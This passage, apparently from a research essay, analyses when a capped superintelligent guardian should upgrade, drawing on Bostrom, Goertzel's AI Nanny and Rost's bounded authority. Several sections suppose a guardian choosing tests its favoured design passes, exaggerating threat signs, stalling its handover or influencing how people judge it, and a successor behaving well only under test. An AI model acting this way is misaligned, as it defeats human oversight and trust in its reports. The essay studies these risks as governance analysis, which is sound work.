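Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. Bostrom openly acknowledges this limit, but Häggström regards the disclaimer as a way of promoting a reckless conclusion without defending it. He adds that the paper pays little attention to what people prefer and none to whether they consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he fears what could happen if policymakers took the calculations literally.

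In comments on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit argued that people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Habryka argued that the person-affecting stance practically settles the answer before the modelling begins. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the stance as a complete view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He had planned a second analysis based on existential risk, but said it "might never get done".

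One commenter tested how much the stance matters by rebuilding the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years, and these people could still expect to live about another thousand years. For people willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. This supports Habryka's criticism, since even modest concern for future people makes the best delay much longer.

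In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of people the launch kills. A commenter objected that this makes a 97% chance of killing everyone equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, but in the second there would be survivors who could rebuild, and in the first there would probably be none. A guardian whose task is to prevent existential catastrophe would have to treat these outcomes very differently.

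### The same upgrade, judged by a guardian

In the guardian model, if study reduces *p* at a constant rate *r*, the guardian should upgrade once *p* has fallen to

(*h* − *h*′)/(*h* − *h*′ + *r*).

This has almost the same form as Bostrom's threshold, so most of the difference comes from the numbers. Bostrom's starting death rate is 2.5% a year because it includes ageing, disease and accidents. The guardian's hazard of 0.1% per century is about 2,500 times smaller because it includes only existential catastrophes.

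In the earlier example of an upgrade with a 5% risk that halves every century, when to upgrade depends on what the guardian values. If it valued only the lifespans of people alive today, and the upgrade would extend them from 40 years to 1,400, Bostrom's threshold would be about 76%, so it should upgrade immediately. Given the same facts, a guardian that cared only about humanity's survival should wait about 530 years.

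If the first guardian could cure ageing without an upgrade, it would remove most of the person-affecting case for haste. Bostrom considers a version in which death rates fall to their long-term level before the launch. Pauses are longer in that version, although a 3% discount rate keeps the change modest.

Bostrom's idea that research speeds up once the real system exists also applies to a guardian, which could study a finished design before giving it any power. However, the tests in his model would help a guardian less. A system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time, and one with a 5% risk fails 5% of the time. Such tests are good at exposing terrible designs, but a guardian needs to tell a risk of 5% from one of 0.13%, and both designs would pass nearly every time. A design would have to pass about 46 independent tests in a row to raise the odds that it has the lower risk rather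 than the higher one tenfold.

A guardian could also keep putting off an upgrade it ought to make. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who always decides not to enter the cold water just yet, and thinks endless delay is more of a worry when a single dominant actor controls the timing. The waiting rule itself does not cause this problem, because if a guardian recalculates after a century of study, *p* will have fallen and the remaining wait will be a century shorter. But a guardian that raised its standard of safety each time it met the old one could wait forever.

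### Where the simple model can mislead

A guardian does not know its own hazard, and treating the average as the true value can be badly wrong over long periods. Suppose *h* is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% per century, so the average is still 0.1%, and an upgrade would cut any hazard to a tenth. Over a hundred centuries, the break-even risk is 8.2%, compared with 8.6% if the hazard were known to be 0.1%. Over 10,000 centuries, it is about 12%, compared with 99.99%. The difference arises because an upgrade helps only if the hazard is above zero, and there is an even chance that a frozen guardian would be safe without one. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore weakens the case for accepting a huge risk for the sake of the very distant future.

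Some hazards would threaten the guardian equally whether or not it upgraded. Adding 1% per century to both *h* and *h*′ lowers humanity's chance of surviving a hundred centuries, after a successful upgrade, from 99% to 36%. The break-even risk stays the same because it depends only on the difference between *h* and *h*′. The guardian should count a danger as a reason to upgrade only if the upgrade would help with that danger.

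Failures of different upgrades may also share a cause. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the guardian's method for aligning successors is good, with a risk of 0.1% per upgrade, and a 10% chance that it is poor, with a risk of 9.1%. The average risk of a first upgrade is still 1%, but the chance that a hundred upgrades all succeed is 81%, instead of the 37% it would be if failures were independent. Most of the danger comes in the early upgrades, which reveal whether the method is poor, but the guardian may not survive to use that information.

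Falling risks are less reassuring when upgrades can fail from a shared cause. If there is a 5% chance that the guardian is wrong about its learning and the risk stays at 1% for every upgrade, the chance of an endless series succeeding falls from 98% to 93%. The guardian cannot reduce that 5% by making more upgrades with the same method.

The model also treats every failed upgrade as a total loss. If a future under a successful guardian is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, let a failed upgrade be worth *v*. The break-even risk becomes

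(e^(−*h*′*T*) − e^(−*hT*)) / (e^(−*h*′*T*) − *v*).

Over a hundred centuries, the break-even risk is 8.6% when *v* is 0. If the successor's goals were slightly wrong and the future were half as good, it would be about 17%. But some failures might be worse than extinction. Several commenters on Bostrom's paper suggested that powerful people could use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude or torment. If such a future were as bad as the successful one is good, *v* would be −1 and the break-even risk would fall to 4.3%.

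Discounting can change the answer even more. Suppose the guardian values every century that humanity survives, but discounts the future at a rate ρ. It should then upgrade now, instead of never, if

*p* < (*h* − *h*′)/(*h* + ρ).

With no discounting, the break-even risk is 90%. With a discount rate of 1% per century, it is about 8%, and with Bostrom's 3% per year, it is 0.03%. An impatient guardian that cares only about survival should therefore almost never upgrade, since it would take the risk now and receive most of the benefit later. As in Bostrom's models, upgrading could become worthwhile if it also made life much better immediately.

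*T* has an enormous effect on the break-even risk, but much less effect on when a guardian that can wait should upgrade. In the example where *p* starts at 5% and halves every century, *T* does not appear in the waiting rule. The best time to upgrade is after 5.3 centuries whether humanity's future lasts a thousand years or a billion, and upgrading then is better than never upgrading if that future lasts more than about 670 years. The guardian can therefore decide what to do this century without knowing how long humanity might last, but it needs to know how much safer the upgrade would be in a hundred years and what could go wrong in the meantime.

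## What people give up, and how a temporary cap would end

An upgrade could change humanity's chance of survival, and it might also let the guardian cure diseases, make people richer, give them access to other solar systems and answer questions that nobody can answer now. How much of this people lose under a cap depends on what the guardian can already do and how tightly it restricts everyone else.

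### What a cap costs

The number of deaths a cap would cause depends on which treatments the guardian can already develop. According to Bostrom, disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. At that rate, about 12 billion people would die if a cap held back cures for two centuries. But a capped guardian is still superintelligent and can use the abilities it has. If it can already cure ageing, the cap causes no deaths from ageing. People lose only the treatments that neither the guardian nor the systems it permits can develop.

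The more a guardian has already done for people, the less risk they should accept for an upgrade. Bostrom's simplest launch model can also include quality of life. People alive today gain from a launch if its risk is below

1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀),

where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after the launch, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates. For a first superintelligence that only lengthens life, the limit is 97%. Suppose, however, that a guardian has already brought the death rate as low as it will go, and an upgrade would make life 10% better. The limit is then about 9%. Even that is generous, because the formula leaves out everyone not yet born and assumes that the guardian will never have another chance to upgrade.

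*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. A capped guardian could allow much of this, since most inventions would not help anyone build a rival. If it held back research in general, the losses would grow over time. If incomes would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, a century without growth would leave them at about a seventh of what they could have been.

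People can wait longer to settle space, because most stars will last for billions of years. A cap would keep people from reaching other solar systems only if the guardian's present abilities were not enough to get them there, or if it kept everyone at home because it could not police distant settlements.

Missing moral knowledge is harder to notice, because people with a mistaken view usually think they are right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists digital beings that deserve moral consideration among the challenges ahead. If such beings can suffer and nobody realises it, a cap might prolong the mistake. Moral progress doesn't always need more capable minds, since people turned against slavery without becoming more intelligent. But some questions about consciousness may require experiments that the guardian forbids, or reasoning it isn't capable of.

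### The Gatekeeper and permanent stagnation

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one of them, a superintelligence called the Gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are common and some people have merged with machines, but technological progress is "forever stymied".

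People give up more under the Gatekeeper than they would need to under a capped guardian. The Gatekeeper prevents them from building a superintelligence and does nothing else for them. It would not cure their diseases or deflect an asteroid that they could not deflect themselves. A guardian that capped itself permanently could do both, but it would still limit what people could ever achieve.

Whether such a ceiling counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on the definition. If the term covers only extinction and unrecoverable collapse, a comfortable world that never advances doesn't qualify. Bostrom's wider definition also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. *Existential risk is badly named* calls dangers of this second kind "stagnation risks". It argues that most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction,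 but that the importance of preventing stagnation depends heavily on which developments someone values and how much. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, usually have in mind technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology that is physically and practically possible.

This disagreement greatly affects how much risk a guardian should accept. Suppose a permanently capped future would be worth a fraction *s* of the future after a successful upgrade, and both would be equally safe. A guardian that had to choose once and for all should upgrade if the successor risk is below 1 − *s*. Someone who thinks long, healthy lives on Earth are nearly as good as anything could be might put *s* at 0.99 and accept a risk of up to 1%. Someone who thinks most of the value lies in a civilisation spread across many galaxies would see permanent stagnation as nearly as bad as extinction,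 and might put *s* at 0.1 and accept a risk of up to 90%.

These two people would agree much more about a temporary cap. In the earlier example of an upgrade with a 5% risk that halves every century, the best time to upgrade was after about 5.3 centuries. If life after the upgrade would be so good that everything before it hardly counted, the guardian should maximise the chance of getting there, and the best time would be after about 5.1 centuries. Forgone benefits barely shorten the wait because upgrading early gains only a few centuries of a very long future, while a failed upgrade loses all of it. However, the people who live and die during the wait would miss those benefits, and they may reasonably object.

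### How much weaker systems could supply

A guardian could reduce that loss by letting people use AI systems less capable than itself. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes a similar proposal for a world without superintelligence. It argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, and proposes banning those while allowing what it calls "Tool AI". These tools could include a program that is superhuman at one game, or a general system that answers questions but does not act on its own. Developers could also combine several components, none of them close to general intelligence, into a larger system that people can monitor.

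The essay argues that such tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Many of the most capable systems, such as those for scientific prediction, are already narrow, and medicine has plenty of human researchers who could use them. The essay accepts that curing all diseases would take longer, which it calls "a real cost", but holds that people lose little by waiting because almost everyone will still get the rewards once AI is safe. That is plausible for a delay of a few years. If the delay lasts several decades, most people now alive will miss those rewards unless the tools can greatly extend their lives.

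The case for tools is stronger under a guardian in one respect, because the permitted level of capability could be well above human ability, giving researchers better tools than the essay describes. But the guardian would have to apply its limit to each combined system, since parts that are harmless on their own could together form a rival.

Some benefits cannot come from weaker systems. Goertzel hopes that, once the AI Nanny has gone, some copies of himself will gradually merge with immensely powerful AI minds while others stay much as they are. A system below the cap can't give people this, because the merged minds would themselves exceed it. A permanent cap would rule out such mergers, and a temporary one would delay them.

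### A date for the handover

The Nanny's mandate is to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a somewhat arbitrary number. Goertzel chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up, and then leaves. He says he has no idea what should happen after the 200 years, and the period exists so that people can find out what is possible.

A cap with a fixed end date may last too long. If people learned how to build a safe successor 20 years into a 200-year cap, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel recommends patience, replying that nobody will be dying in the meantime if the Nanny works well. At a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per century, the extra wait would carry a 0.18% risk, so patience is reasonable if the Nanny is as good as Goertzel hopes.

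The date may also be too early. Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again if nobody has solved the problem after 200 years, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. But someone would need the power to do this. A Nanny that followed its mandate strictly might hand control of the world to an unsafe AI on schedule, but allowing extensions would remove the guarantee that its rule would end.

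In the discussion that Althaus started, jimrandomh pointed out a conflict between two of the Nanny's instructions. It must stop people from developing threatening technologies, but a more intelligent AI is a threatening technology, and preparing one takes research and prototypes. Carl Shulman suggested that the Nanny would probably stop only unauthorised or unsupervised research. This removes the contradiction, but then the Nanny decides who may work on its replacement. It could delay the handover indefinitely by refusing permission, perhaps because it sincerely thought each project too dangerous. The approved projects would also produce the designs that the ban was meant to prevent.

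Richard Kennaway objected that governments often introduce temporary measures to be repealed when the time is right, and that time tends never to come. Robert Peel introduced Britain's present income tax as a temporary measure in 1842, though he had opposed the tax before the previous year's election. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time. The example shows that an expiry date does not end a measure that people have come to rely on, and people would rely on a guardian far more than on a tax. But the example is weaker evidence that renewal is a mistake. Parliament may renew the tax because it still needs the money, and people might renew a cap because upgrading was still unsafe.

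A guardian's wish to protect people would be enough to keep it in power if it thought the handover slightly too risky every time it checked. It could therefore stay even without a lust for power, which Goertzel would say the Nanny lacks because the saying that power corrupts is about human psychology.

The Roman office of dictator is a more encouraging precedent. It gave one person full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, attributes the office's success to limits that a guardian would lack. A dictator was only somewhat more powerful than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. When such pressures weaken, emergency powers tend to expand and last.

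### Conditions for lifting a cap

A guardian could instead keep its cap until a specific condition is met. Three conditions seem natural, and for each, someone has to judge whether it holds.

**A temporary cap could end once the guardian shows that an upgrade would preserve its goals.** The guardian would be the best judge of the technical evidence, but it would be assessing its own upgrade. If it wanted to grow, it could choose tests that the design it preferred would pass. If it was too cautious, it could demand stronger proof each time. People could limit both problems by agreeing on the tests and the pass mark before any design exists. They would still depend on the guardian to explain the results, and a design with different goals might recognise the tests and behave well during them. A rival might also overtake the guardian before the proof was ready.

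**A rival appears.** The guardian would almost certainly have to judge for itself whether this has happened, because it runs the surveillance and may have only days to act. Suppose a rival doubles in strength every month and is a quarter as strong as the guardian when discovered. The guardian then has two months to build, test and install a successor before the rival catches up. Reacting to fainter signs would give it more time but cause more false alarms. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, there is an 87% chance of at least one in 200 years, so the cap would probably end before the Nanny's deadline. An enemy could also fake the signs, and a guardian that wanted to upgrade could exaggerate them.

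**A hazard exceeds the guardian's reach.** People can check some claims of this kind. Astronomers could confirm that an asteroid was coming, and engineers could estimate whether the guardian was able to deflect it. A warning about unfamiliar physics would be much harder to check. Rost describes how an authority can expand in a crisis by acting beyond its mandate and asking for approval afterwards, which people are likely to give if it succeeded. A guardian could lift its cap in the same way. A danger that the guardian cannot conceive of would not trigger this condition. Even when the danger is known, there may be too little time, because a plague can spread in weeks and testing a successor may take years.

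The guardian could make the last two conditions less dangerous by lifting only part of the cap. If it could not stop a plague, it might build a better tool for designing vaccines without changing its own core. This would not be enough against a rival that was better at strategy.

### A successor in reserve

If the guardian prepared a successor in advance and kept it switched off until an emergency, it could spend centuries testing the successor instead of weeks. It could also make the successor only slightly more capable than itself, so that several testers could check it.

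A reserve is most useful when its risk is too high for normal times but acceptable in an emergency. Suppose the successor would go wrong 5% of the time but would otherwise defeat a rival that has a 30% chance of destroying humanity. Using it cuts the risk from 30% to 5%. In a quiet century, when the risk is only 0.1%, the guardian should leave it off. Once further testing has made the successor safe enough to use even in quiet times, the guardian no longer has a reason to hold it back.

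The reserve also creates dangers. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone stole the successor or switched it on by mistake, the chance over 500 years would be about 5%. The guardian could store the design in separate parts, or require several people to approve its use, but each precaution would delay deployment. The successor would also become outdated. A design more capable than the guardian today might be well behind a hidden rival in a century, and each redesign would need new tests.

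### Who should decide

The guardian understands the risks of an upgrade better than anyone else, but people have to live with the result. Rost examines how far people could keep such a system under their authority. "Bounded superintelligent authority", as Rost defines it, must meet five conditions:

1. An AI system that is far more capable than any person or human institution has a defined role in government.
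2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified domain, such as monitoring existential risks.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role.
5. The arrangement needs periodic reauthorisation.

Under the last two conditions, people could decide at each reauthorisation whether to keep the cap, allow an upgrade or replace the guardian. Rost doesn't claim that such an arrangement is feasible or desirable, and finds serious problems with it even if the AI sincerely tries to do its job.

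The main problem is that people could not judge the system's work. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they can see whether inflation is on target, question its officials and replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. Rost expects the checks on a superintelligent authority to weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate what the system does. The system might also influence the measures people use to judge it.

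Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by its results. Preventing existential catastrophe is hard to judge this way. If a century passes without a catastrophe, people can't easily tell whether the guardian prevented one or there was little danger, and if it fails, there may be no survivors to vote against it. Reauthorisation could also become a formality, because people too afraid to lose their protection would have no real choice.

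These difficulties do not justify leaving the decision to the guardian alone. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that superior knowledge gives someone the right to rule. A guardian may know that an upgrade carries a 1% risk, but that does not determine whether people should accept that risk for longer lives or new worlds. It would be reasonable to require both to agree, so that the guardian could refuse an upgrade it thought unsafe and people could refuse one they did not want. This would protect people from hasty upgrades sought for their benefits, but reaching agreement might take too long when the guardian faced a rival. People could authorise emergency upgrades in advance, but then the guardian would decide what counted as an emergency.

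Rost's analysis partly supports a cap, because the problems get worse as the capability gap widens, and an upgrade would widen it. During a cap, people could use better tools to understand the guardian's reasoning. But if the guardian keeps every other system well below its own level, it also limits the tools people can use to check it. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals might check one another. That would avoid relying on a single authority, but each system could be a rival to the others.

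### Waiting periods at AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to experiment with small temporary limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The proposal, as quoted by Lifland, would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen this wait over time, and describes the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of competitive and investor pressure.

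These waits are rate limits with a fixed end. Lifland expects a 14-day wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait to delay it by about two months, if the waits applied throughout the period of rapid AI progress. Lifland would prefer a longer wait but thinks even the short one is useful practice.

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is closer to a conditional cap. The company will extend the delay beyond January 2027 if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security, according to BNN Bloomberg. Amodei rejects a general pause, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. In both cases Anthropic judges whether the condition has been met, although it has a commercial interest in continuing. Amodei's proposed law would add mandatory outside testing and require companies to give independent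 evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Human evaluators can still understand much of what an AI company does, but would find it far harder to check a guardian's reasons for keeping or lifting its cap.
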